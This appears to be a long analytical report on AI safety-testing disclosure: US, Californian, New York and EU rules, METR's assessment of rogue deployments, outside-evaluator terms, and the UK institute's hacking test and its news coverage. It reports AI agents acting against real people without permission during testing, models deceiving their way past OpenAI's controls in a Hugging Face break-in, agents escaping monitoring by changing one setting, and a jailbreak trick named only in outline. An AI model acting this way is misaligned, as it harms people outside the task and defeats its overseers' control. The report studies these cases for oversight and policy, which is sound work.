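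Nobody has shown that the framework has favoured anyone, but there are grounds for suspicion. In April the White House removed the centre's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days. Unnamed sources told the Journal that some officials attributed the removal to the administration's feud with the company. The directive against Anthropic's models came two months later. The jailbreak may fully explain it, but without published criteria, outsiders cannot check whether the government would have treated a rival's model the same way, and an administration that acts fairly cannot prove that it does.

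Critics predict that secrecy will reduce public trust, which is plausible, but they offer no measurements. Jake Taylor, who set up the centre and now runs an AI company, argues in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026) for public tests whose results people can interpret, because AI abilities are growing faster than anyone's capacity to check them. Public tests suffer from contamination, so they would need regular replacement or a private counterpart like PortBench.

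A proposal in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) would leave the benchmarks classified. Research centres that already work for the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would assess the testing standards, so the NSA would no longer both set the standards and judge every model against them. The centre's parent agency would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner, based on what an organisation does. This is a sensible minimum, and the government would not have to reveal any secrets worth keeping. The assessors would be independent of AI companies but not of the government, which pays them, so they would be better placed to catch technical mistakes than political favours.

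## Laws that make developers publish, and what may be blacked out

Although the US government keeps its own AI testing secret, California has required the largest developers to publish summaries of their test results since 1 January 2026, and New York will require the same from 1 January 2027. The European Union (EU) has been able to fine developers of the most advanced models since 2 August 2026. All three jurisdictions let developers withhold sensitive details from the public, but they differ most in whether a regulator can see those details.

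### Three sets of rules

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law on 29 September 2025, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). It applies to companies that have trained, or started to train, a "frontier model", meaning one whose training takes more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties fall on companies with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

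The law, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), requires these large developers to publish two documents. One is a safety framework, which describes how the developer sets danger thresholds, tests models against them and decides whether to release a model. The other is a transparency report, due by the release of each new or substantially changed frontier model. It must summarise the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. An ordinary model report counts as a transparency report if it includes these summaries.

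New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally differed from California's law but now follows it closely. Governor Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's alert. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls the frameworks and transparency reports that the two laws require identical, but the wording on frameworks differs slightly. California requires a developer's framework to describe how it "approaches" each topic, while New York requires a description "in detail" of how it "handles" each one, according to New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026). A vague framework might therefore satisfy California's law but not New York's.

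New York also lets a new office in its Department of Financial Services make rules, including further publication requirements (the amending bill is on the New York State Senate's website). The office could later require developers to publish test scores or comparisons with humans, for example, without waiting for the legislature.

The EU's AI Act applies its safety duties to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". ComplianceHub.Wiki gives the usual threshold as 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The commitment to publish safety tests comes from the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), rather than from the Act itself. Signing the code is one way for developers to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission notes that the chapter applies to only a small number of companies.

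Under the code, a developer sends a full model report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. It can skip the summary for a model that is no riskier than an earlier one that went through the full process. Under a separate chapter, the developer gives the AI Office technical documentation on request. The code only recommends publishing that documentation, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

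| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Starts on 1 January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 |
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | The same, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, usually above 10^25 operations |
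| What the public gets | Safety framework, and summaries of risk assessments and results by the time of release | The same | Summaries of the framework and model report, where necessary for dealing with systemic risk |
| What only the authority gets | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months, and incident reports within 15 days | The same summaries, and incident reports within 72 hours | The full framework and model report, and reports of serious incidents |
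| Grounds for removing material | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, other laws | The same | Keeping safeguards effective, protecting sensitive commercial information |
| Who checks the removals | Nobody in particular. The developer describes and justifies them, and keeps the original for five years | The same | The AI Office can compare the summary with the full report |
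| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

These rules are not on hold. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order aimed at limiting state regulation of AI, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions. But a president cannot repeal a state law by order, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling, and New York went ahead with its final amendment three months after the order. SB 53 does give way where federal law overrides it, and both states can accept a federal incident-reporting rule in place of their own if it is at least as strict.

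In Europe, the AI Omnibus package postponed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems to December 2027, and to August 2028 for those built into regulated products, but the rules on general-purpose models went ahead. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists these delays and announces that enforcement of other AI Act rules is starting.

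### Dangers the American definitions miss

A computing threshold is easy to apply, but it measures the computation used to train a model rather than what the model can do. If better training methods let a company build a more dangerous model with 8 × 10^25 operations, neither state would require a transparency report on it, however large the company. EU rules would probably cover it. California's legislators seem to have expected this problem, because SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend updates to the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027.

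The definition of catastrophic risk leaves a less obvious gap. Both states define it as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

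The law covers a model that helps a person make a weapon, but it covers hacking only when the model acts largely by itself. If a test showed that a model makes a human hacker ten times faster, a developer could argue that the law doesn't cover that result. Developers do publish such results, but partly by choice. The European code is broader, since it has developers assess how a model could enable large-scale cyberattacks, whether or not a person directs them.

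The civil penalties for failing to publish also apply only to large developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model has to publish the model's release date, intended uses and a few other basic facts, but neither law sets a fine if it doesn't.

### One test result under each set of rules

Loaf 3, the imaginary sourdough model, scored 70% without safeguards. With them, it scored 5%, or 45% when users tried the grandmother letter. Suppose sourdough were deadly enough to count as a catastrophic risk, and a large developer released Loaf 3 in California, New York and Europe in February 2027.

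In the two American states, the developer would have to publish a summary of the result. Neither law mentions scores, confidence intervals, human comparisons or example questions. The developer might try to comply with one sentence: "We tested Loaf 3 for help with sourdough and judged the risk low with our safeguards in place." Large developers usually publish much more, but they already did so before these laws existed.

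The grandmother letter is a harder case. If the developer's report described the trick, the developer could black out the wording to protect public safety, but would have to say what kind of information was missing and why, as far as it could without giving the trick away. A developer writing a summary could leave the trick out instead. Neither law treats an omission from a summary as a redaction, so the developer wouldn't have to explain it or keep a fuller version. The redaction rules are sensible, but they apply mainly to developers that were willing to write the sensitive passage.

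Both laws offer some protection by forbidding materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A developer that knew about the 45% but published the 5% as proof that its safeguards work could be breaking this rule. Having acted reasonably and in good faith is a defence, and the developer might claim it, perhaps on the grounds that it expected to fix the problem within days.

The attorney general would first have to find out about the 45%, and SB 53 gives the state no routine way to do that. An employee might report it, and the law protects employees who manage these risks if they reasonably believe they are revealing a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public.

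State regulators would see little more of this test than the public would. Neither law makes a developer send regulators the full results for a released model. The developer keeps any blacked-out text for five years, and neither law names anyone who may inspect it. The American rule on chemical plants at least gave the government every plant's full worst-case analysis before restricting what residents could see.

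The AI Office would see far more. It would receive the full model report, which should cover both how dangerous Loaf 3 is and how well its safeguards work, and it could ask for further documents or access to the model. The European public could get less than the American public if the developer decided that a summary was unnecessary, but a developer is unlikely to hide from Europeans a report that it has to put on its website for Californians. The two approaches therefore support each other, because the American laws require a public summary and the AI Office can tell whether that summary is fair.

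The state laws require a public report only for models made available to third parties. If the developer used Loaf 3 only in its own offices, it would instead send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of the risk from internal use. In California the developer can choose any reasonable schedule for these summaries, while in New York the office has to agree to the schedule.

An earlier version of SB 53 would have made these internal assessments public. Lawmakers later made them confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. Their stated reason in the final law for keeping the assessments confidential is that they may contain information that could threaten public safety. Some surely do, which justifies removing the dangerous passages, as the law allows for released models, but not withholding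 every assessment in full.

### What the rules have produced so far

The most visible result is longer safety frameworks. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. It also found that the frameworks "have weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. The deadlines may not be the only reason for the updates, since developers also revise their frameworks when their models improve.

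These frameworks matter more now that both states can penalise a large developer for breaking its own. The threat of a penalty makes promises more credible, but it also rewards companies for promising little. A promise to "consider appropriate measures" is much harder to break than a commitment to add safeguards above a score of 60%. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) used 65 criteria, adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries, to assess what the frameworks of 12 companies commit them to. Regulators could use a similar list to detect whether companies weaken their promises once breaking them can lead to a fine.

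Outsiders can't judge the confidential filings. California and New York exempt incident reports from public-records requests but promise annual reports with anonymous, combined information. California's first is due on 1 January 2027 and New York's a year later. Because there are only a handful of large developers, even those reports may have to be vague to avoid identifying anyone.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in July shows how little the public can learn. It isn't clear that SB 53 required a report. Nobody was killed or injured, and the damage was presumably far below $1 billion. The remaining ground for requiring one would be that the models had used deception to get past OpenAI's controls in a way that showed a materially greater catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to bring out such behaviour. Lawyers could dispute almost every part of that condition. If OpenAI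 did file a report, the state would keep it confidential.

Regulators have also taken little visible enforcement action. New York's law has not yet taken effect. In Europe, developers' duties began in 2025, but the Commission could not investigate, order changes or impose fines until August 2026, as Soares (2026) explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission says it prefers to start with private "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and that it would continue them after August and might hold more. Such talks may fix problems faster than a court case, but because they are private, the public cannot tell a developer that complied from the start from one that needed months of persuading.

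The EU can also take stronger measures, such as demanding information, testing models itself and ordering a developer to reduce a risk, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). In the most extreme case, it can have a model withdrawn from the market, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* It can also make promises a developer makes in talks with the EU legally binding.

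The size of the fines also matters, because a company tempted to hide a bad result will weigh the gain against the likely cost. Suppose a developer has a turnover of €20 billion and a 10% chance of being caught. The largest European fine would be €600 million, so the expected fine is at most €60 million. In California, the expected fine for one violation is at most $100,000, which is trivial for a company of that size. Bad publicity and the cost of a lawsuit might deter the company more than the fine.

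### Whether an auditor should look under the black ink

An outside auditor could check redactions without making anything public. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, a draft of California's SB 53 would have required developers to undergo annual third-party audits of their compliance with their own safety protocols. The requirement would have started in 2030, to give the new auditing industry time to grow. The final law doesn't require these audits and only requires developers to describe how they use third parties.

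Other states have returned to the idea of outside verification. Charnock and colleagues note that Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check that they comply. In May 2026, New York State Senator Gounardes introduced a bill that would add third-party verification to the RAISE Act (Smith Moses, 2026), and it went to committee.

Developers accept outside checks in principle but want to decide when to use them. A report by the Frontier Model Forum (2025) describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, add independence and supplement a developer's own expertise "where appropriate". This qualification leaves developers wide discretion, and they may be least willing to share the tests that most need an outside opinion.

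A compliance audit would help only partly. An auditor could confirm that a developer tested Loaf 3, published a summary and kept the blacked-out text for five years without checking whether the 5% gives a false impression. To check that, someone who understands the test has to read the full results and be free to publish a conclusion.

### METR's report on four companies

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, came close to having that freedom in early 2026. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their written reasoning, and to private information about how it used and monitored them.

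METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them very hard to stop. It expected that to change substantially within months. Under SB 53, developers would send this kind of finding about internal use to a state office in confidence. METR published it, and no obvious harm followed, which weakens the case for keeping all such assessments secret.

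Under the agreements, METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company decided which of its non-public facts could be published. METR then wrote the public report, with its own conclusions, and no company had the right to approve it. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information. Under earlier arrangements, companies could review and approve some of METR's reports.

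METR discloses that, in return, it let any company leave the project without public notice at any time before approving the use of its information. Readers therefore can't know whether another company joined and then dropped out after seeing an unflattering draft. The companies could also remove or anonymise any non-public fact about themselves.

The report opens with a statement that, except where it notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to METR's conclusions. This is useful because readers can't tell whether a black bar hides an employee's name or a failed test, but METR had seen the redacted text.

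The statement is only as reliable as METR's judgement, though, and METR needed the companies' goodwill. METR acknowledges that it set a relatively high bar for objecting to redactions, and that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't solidly defend and that weren't particularly relevant. Leaving out a claim you can't defend is good editing, but METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, which is a more serious loss. A regulator or a large customer would want to know which of the four had the weakest monitoring, and that company has the most reason to prefer a report that doesn't make this obvious.

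METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls the study the most rigorous independent assessment of catastrophic risks from AI development. That may well be true, but METR is not a neutral judge.

A later investigation of a real incident was less independent. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, studied how OpenAI's models had behaved in the Hugging Face break-in. The two groups could describe the scope and terms of their work, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. The groups negotiated with OpenAI over how to describe the redactions, and said at the top of their report whether any important omissions were left undescribed because the two sides couldn't agree on wording. They also edited the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. These edits may have improved the report, but a change of emphasis can soften a finding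 without any visible redaction.

### Giving the evaluator the pen

In September 2026 Charnock and colleagues proposed making the better parts of these arrangements standard for evaluators who work inside AI companies. Evaluators would control the text, apart from narrow redactions, and would say whether the redactions matter. If the two sides could not settle a disagreement, they could publish it beside the findings. The developer would have to publish which recommendations it accepts, when it will carry them out, and why it rejects the rest.

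A flaw that METR found at Anthropic in an earlier project shows how this might work. Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal agents covered only traffic labelled as coming from a particular product, and changing a single setting was enough to remove the label and escape monitoring. Until Anthropic repaired the flaw, it would have had good reason to redact the name of the setting, but not the fact that agents could escape monitoring. METR could have published that fact with a note that the missing detail did not affect its conclusion.

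The proposal's limits on redaction resemble those suggested by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei would let a developer remove material that is security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to someone else, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable. But most unfavourable findings are also commercially sensitive. If customers would leave on learning that a company's monitoring failed, the company can truthfully call the failure commercially sensitive. A narrower rule would protect methods, code and customers' details but never the existence or seriousness of a safety problem. SB 53's term "trade secrets" is somewhat better than "commercially sensitive" because a failed test is hard to describe as a secret that gives a company an advantage.

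SecureBio takes a simpler approach for its biological tests. When it can publish safely, it releases its own report or statement alongside the developer's, so that the company can't quote its findings out of context. It also publishes corrections if it finds errors or changes its mind. This approach works well for a test that SecureBio designed and ran itself, but an evaluator who depends on a company's private records would still have to negotiate over what to reveal.

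### What developers object to

Developers worry most about leaks. An evaluator with access to internal systems may see unreleased models, training methods and weaknesses in safeguards, and one who works for several companies could accidentally carry knowledge between them. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that other industries manage similar risks with temporary accounts, activity logs, confidentiality agreements and supervised document rooms. Charnock and colleagues add that working on the company's premises and laptops is safer than sending the same material to an outside office. These measures deal well with accidental leaks but are less convincing against a skilled spy, although a company's own employees pose that danger too.

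The legal objection is harder to answer. Board minutes, incident reports and other internal documents may have to be disclosed in a lawsuit once a company has shared them with an outsider. Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators agree to notify the company of any legal demand, where the law allows it, and to seek protective orders. That would help, but such an agreement can't stop a court from ordering disclosure. A company's lawyers may therefore advise it to share less, or to write less down, which would make the evaluation worse.

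Outside evaluation also takes up the time of developers' busy staff. Standard contracts and a single contact person would reduce the burden, and a continuing arrangement avoids starting again each time. Evaluators are short of time too. The investigation at OpenAI was planned for two days and took six, and even then the evaluators could not query the model involved and had to leave much of the analysis to unreliable AI agents. Charnock and colleagues recommend a detailed report every three months, which would need far more trained evaluators than have done this work so far.

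Finally, a developer may not want to pay for an evaluation that could bring it bad publicity. As a concession, an exit clause could let the developer block publication of the findings, as long as the public learns that the evaluation took place, with its purpose and dates. This is better than METR's silent exit, because readers would know that a company had stopped a report. But it would still hide the findings when they matter most. Charnock and colleagues discuss the clause as an option, but they recommend guarantees that developers cannot block publication.

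For now, developers can refuse any of these terms. Amodei has committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators with continuing access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI has promised them access like an employee's. A chief executive can withdraw such a promise, but SB 53 could make that harder. If a large developer wrote the evaluators' publication rights into its safety framework, violating those rights would break the law. The developer could still change the framework, but it would have to publish the new version and justify the change within 30 days.

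## A British hacking test, told to specialists and to the public

Outside evaluators usually have to negotiate with developers over what they may publish. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) also depends on developers for access, but it regularly publishes results for named models. On 1 December 2026 it published the results of a hacking test of two OpenAI models in a technical paper and an accompanying blog post. By the next day, news outlets from Turkey to Indonesia had reported them, so the same results were available in versions written for very different readers.

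### What the institute publishes

AISI says it was set up in 2023, is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and has more than 100 technical staff. It is not a regulator, as Eastern Eye explains, so it can't approve or ban a model. Its influence comes from what it tells developers and ministers privately and what it says publicly.

The institute used to tell the public less. In May 2024 it reported on five chatbots under the names Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find*. Four of them complied with harmful requests in 90% to 100% of cases when testers tried the same attack five times. Readers learned that safeguards in general were weak but couldn't tell which product to avoid. By the end of that year the institute was naming the models it tested.

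AISI now publishes papers, blog posts and testing software. In 2026 it published assessments of the hacking skills of several named models, but up to October its list of posts included no similar assessment of how far a named leading model could help with biological weapons (the two biology posts listed that month were both about specialised tools). AISI does include biology results in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 systems and describes the field as a whole. Reporting them this way is probably sensible, since the details of a biological test are harder to publish safely, but it means the public knows least about the danger that has the fewest remedies.

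The government's announcement of that report has some good plain comparisons. According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, success on "apprentice-level" hacking tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. Most people have some idea of what an apprentice can do, so this means more to them than a benchmark score. The department was less helpful about safeguards. It celebrated that the time testers needed to find a general way past one company's safety rules had risen 40-fold, from minutes to several hours. That is real progress, but several hours is not long for a determined attacker, and testers still got past the safeguards of every system they tried.

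### What happened on Zero Energy

Zero Energy is a cyber range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the institute built it with the American security company SpecterOps, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its defences. The work took five months. Nobody deliberately left a route for the attacker to find, whereas the range that Mythos Preview had completed three times out of ten in April contained one.

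Each model started with no login details on a machine connected to the network. It had to obtain the password hash of an administrator in the company's research section. A password hash is a scrambled form of the password that an intruder can reuse. GPT-6.2 Astra managed this in all 12 attempts. A typical run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra, released earlier, succeeded in all 11 attempts that it completed, with medians of 42.6 hours and $429. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

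GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, but its true success rate could still be below 100%. A model that succeeds 80% of the time would succeed 12 times in a row about 7% of the time (0.8^12). The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 74% to 100%. That interval covers only further attempts on the same network, and the test gives little information about how often the model would succeed on others.

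The result also depended on three conditions. The models' safeguards were off, so the test didn't measure what an ordinary customer could do. The network had automated protection on its machines, but no person or AI was watching for attacks or responding to them, so the models didn't have to avoid notice. The institute had also misconfigured a router, which let the models reach internal systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The models still had to work out how to take over those internal systems.

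Help Net Security lists further limits from the paper. The network had no cloud services and no real users, one set of Windows protections was off for technical reasons, and the software lacked updates released from September 2026 onward. Other limits may instead have made the model look less capable, since a larger budget, better tools or a human guiding it might have improved the results.

The institute emphasised this second group when it called the results "a floor, not a ceiling", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The phrase accurately describes the models' skill under these conditions, but it is misleading about real attacks, because the missing defenders and the head start made the task easier. A reader could easily take it to mean that companies should expect worse than the test. The Hungarian site Qubit's *Öt óra kellett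 az OpenAI modelljének* (2026) draws roughly that conclusion, saying that the models might be capable of even more in reality.

To get from the test to a risk, someone would need several other numbers. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) breaks the problem into the number of attackers, how often they attack, how likely each attack is to succeed, and how much harm a success does. Multiplied together, these give the expected harm:

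expected yearly harm = attackers × attacks per attacker × chance of success × harm per success

Suppose 200 groups each attack 50 companies a year, 1% of attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim £500,000. That comes to 100 successes and £50 million of damage a year. If AI raises the success rate to 3%, the damage triples. If it also raises the number of groups to 2,000, the damage is 30 times the original figure, or £1.5 billion. Zero Energy provides evidence about the chance of success on one network, for an attacker already partly inside, but very little about the number of attackers, which could matter more.

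### What the news reports kept

The abstract of AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that safeguards were off and that the results therefore don't reflect how the models perform in public use. It leaves out the results themselves, so specialists have to open the paper to learn that the models succeeded. News outlets gave the models' success more prominence than the caveat about safeguards.

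Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* put the fastest of the 12 runs in its headline. That run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The article also gave the typical time and cost, which were roughly three times as high, but many people read only headlines. The Jakarta Post wrote that the model "took just over five hours" without saying that this was its best time. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test* gave the $50 cost but not the typical cost of $168.

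Here the median is a fair estimate of the price of a success, because every run of GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded. But the $168 covers only computing, not the cost of obtaining a version without safeguards, which OpenAI doesn't sell to the public, or of first getting into a company's network. Qubit called the $168 an average, though it is the median. That is a small slip here, but it could matter on another test, where one very expensive run might pull the average far above the median.

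Coverage left out the set-up mistake more often than the missing safeguards. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* mentions that safeguards were off and repeats the NCSC's warning that the result is not evidence that a model can evade a security team, but it doesn't mention the extra access. This omission is serious because the institute had meant to test whether a model could work its way in from outside, and the mistake meant that it mostly tested what a model could do with a foothold inside.

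Mathur's article for the Hindustan Times, *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, opens with this. Mathur quotes a plainer account in which the institute wrote that the models had "more access to internal systems" than it had intended. That explains the router fault well to people who don't know what a router does, because it leaves out the mechanism and keeps the consequence. However, Mathur never states that safeguards were off, so a reader might conclude that anyone with a subscription and $168 could do the same. The article also calls Zero Energy "weakly defended", which is how the institute described the easier range from April.

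A few retellings did much better. Anews' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026) is short but gives all three conditions and the number of runs. Enikos.gr's Greek report, *Δύο μοντέλα της OpenAI «έσπασαν» σε λίγες ώρες το δυσκολότερο τεστ κυβερνοασφάλειας*, also gives them, but it puts GPT-6 Astra's record at 11 out of 12 and calls the remaining run a failure, when an infrastructure fault had cut that run short. Counting it as a failure would lower the success rate to 92% without changing the conclusion. If the results were closer, the choice of which runs to exclude could change the conclusion, so testers should always disclose that choice, as the institute did.

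| Report | Safeguards off | No active defenders | Extra access by mistake | Success in every completed run | Median cost of $168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help Net Security | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Enikos.gr | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, but with the interrupted run as a failure | Yes |
| Anews | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Fakti | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, only the $50 run |
| Qubit | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, as an average |
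| Mathur | No | Only by implication | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engadget | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Infosecurity Magazine | Yes | Only by implication | No | Yes | No |
| The Jakarta Post | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

Eight of the nine reports mention the missing safeguards, six mention that nobody was defending the network, and five mention the extra access. These nine are not a random sample of the coverage, but the order makes sense because "safeguards off" is two words and easy to understand, while explaining the set-up mistake takes a sentence and requires some knowledge of how break-ins work. An institute that wants journalists to report a condition should probably put it in the same sentence as the result, in words they can copy.

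Some outlets also reported the test alongside unrelated news. Engadget mentioned an AI-assisted attack that had disabled some online services of Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, and wondered whether AI attacks or even "rogue AI" were behind a series of recent hacks and outages. The attack was real, but the test gives no evidence of who carried it out or which model they used.

### The August incident report

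Four months earlier the institute had published an *Incident Report* about its own testing. On 28 July its security staff noticed unusual data leaving its systems during a hacking test. The report explains that some of the AI agents had acted on the open internet against real people and organisations without being asked to. The institute found 19 such actions in 10 of 122 runs, and no resulting harm in the real world.

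Testers had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. The institute stressed that this was not an escape from a sealed test environment, that the models weren't available to the public in this form, and that it couldn't yet tell how likely the behaviour was elsewhere. It also admitted that it had no live monitoring designed for the test, and that in some runs a mistake in its instructions made the task look impossible by legitimate means.

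Some headlines were as sober as the report. Abdullahi (2026), in *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*, gave the count in the headline and the permissive test conditions in the summary below it. Muncaster (2026), in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, kept close to the institute's wording, though the summary line used "attacked" for what the institute had called action "directed at" people.

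Other coverage was more dramatic. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic models went on a hacking spree* gives the correct counts, but "spree" suggests a burst of separate crimes, and the institute had explained that most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent. Scientific American ran Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* under a headline about agents that went "rogue" with "a heap of deception". Alspach (2026), in *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing*, wrote of testing "gone haywire" and called the institute's description "truly jarring".

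The institute shares responsibility for the alarm, because it had written that it had never before seen risks of autonomy and deception appear so clearly in the real world without specific prompting. Journalists could fairly call that jarring. "Rogue" is a worse choice, because many readers will picture a machine breaking out, which the institute had taken care to rule out.

Errors in the counts are easier to judge. Eastern Eye reported the 122 runs as 122 AI systems and said 10 of them had targeted real websites. The institute had tested seven models, and only two of them did anything like this. In another article, Eastern Eye reported "19 security incidents", although the institute had counted 19 actions within a single incident and warned that they were not separate. That article was otherwise careful and got most of the conditions right.

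The institute's headline figure also combines models with quite different results. The figure, ten runs out of 122 or 8%, seems to describe AI agents in general.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| The other five models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

One in five, the rate for one model, is much more worrying than one in twelve. The institute published the numbers needed for this calculation but left readers to do it themselves. The rates are also less reliable than they look, because agents in some runs found and used material left by earlier agents, so the runs weren't independent.

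Each organisation involved emphasised the part that concerned it most. OpenAI stressed that the test set-up did not reflect ordinary use. The NCSC called the incidents a serious reminder of the risks and mentioned neither the counts nor the test conditions. Khaleej Times' *UK's AI safety test exposes how agents insert malicious codes* (2026), published nearly three weeks later, was more useful to an ordinary reader than either statement. It said that the AI had not escaped, explained why, and added that public AI systems were not suddenly attacking people. The delay may have helped by giving the writer time to find out which misunderstanding needed correcting.

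### How people read "likely"

After the Zero Energy test, Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said it was possible and "perhaps likely" that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks on their own. People will interpret that statement in very different ways.

Sherman Kent gives the classic example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In a 1951 report, he and his colleagues in American intelligence called an attack on Yugoslavia that year a "serious possibility". Kent had meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase what they had meant, their answers ranged from a 20% chance to an 80% chance.

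Readers can misread probability words even when those words have official definitions. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) defines each of its probability words with a range; for example, "very likely" means a chance above 90%. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, gave sentences from IPCC reports to people in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the panel intended. They did better when the range appeared beside the word in the sentence instead of in a separate table.

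Words can make a rare danger seem more likely than it is. Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004), in *Comparison of two methods of presenting risk information to patients about the side effects of medicines*, asked 120 patients taking statins about possible side effects. Patients told that constipation was "common", the official European term for a chance between 1% and 10%, estimated the risk at 34% on average. Those told that it affected 2.5% of patients estimated 8% on average, which was much closer but still about three times the stated figure.

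British intelligence assessments normally reserve "likely" for a chance of 55% to 75%. It isn't clear what "perhaps likely" would mean on that scale, or which uncertainty Haigh had in mind. Britain has so many company networks that at least one is almost certainly vulnerable to these models. A manager would want to know whether the share of vulnerable networks is nearer 1% or 40%, and the NCSC may have no good estimate. If it has none, "we don't know how many" would be more informative than a probability word, and inventing a figure would be worse than either.

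### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Officials often worry that people will stop believing them if they admit what they don't know. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020) tested this in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran five experiments, including one on the BBC News website, with a total of 5,780 people. Readers saw numbers on subjects such as migration and global warming, either alone, with a range, or with a verbal statement that the number was uncertain. They noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, and mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words.

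The institute could therefore probably write "12 out of 12, which fits a true success rate anywhere from 74% to 100%" without losing much of its readers' trust. A vague warning that the results "should be interpreted with caution" may lose more trust and gives people less information. But the experiments dealt with ordinary statistical uncertainty, not mistakes. Readers might react more harshly to an admission that the testers set up a router wrongly, and presumably more harshly still if they learned of it from someone else.

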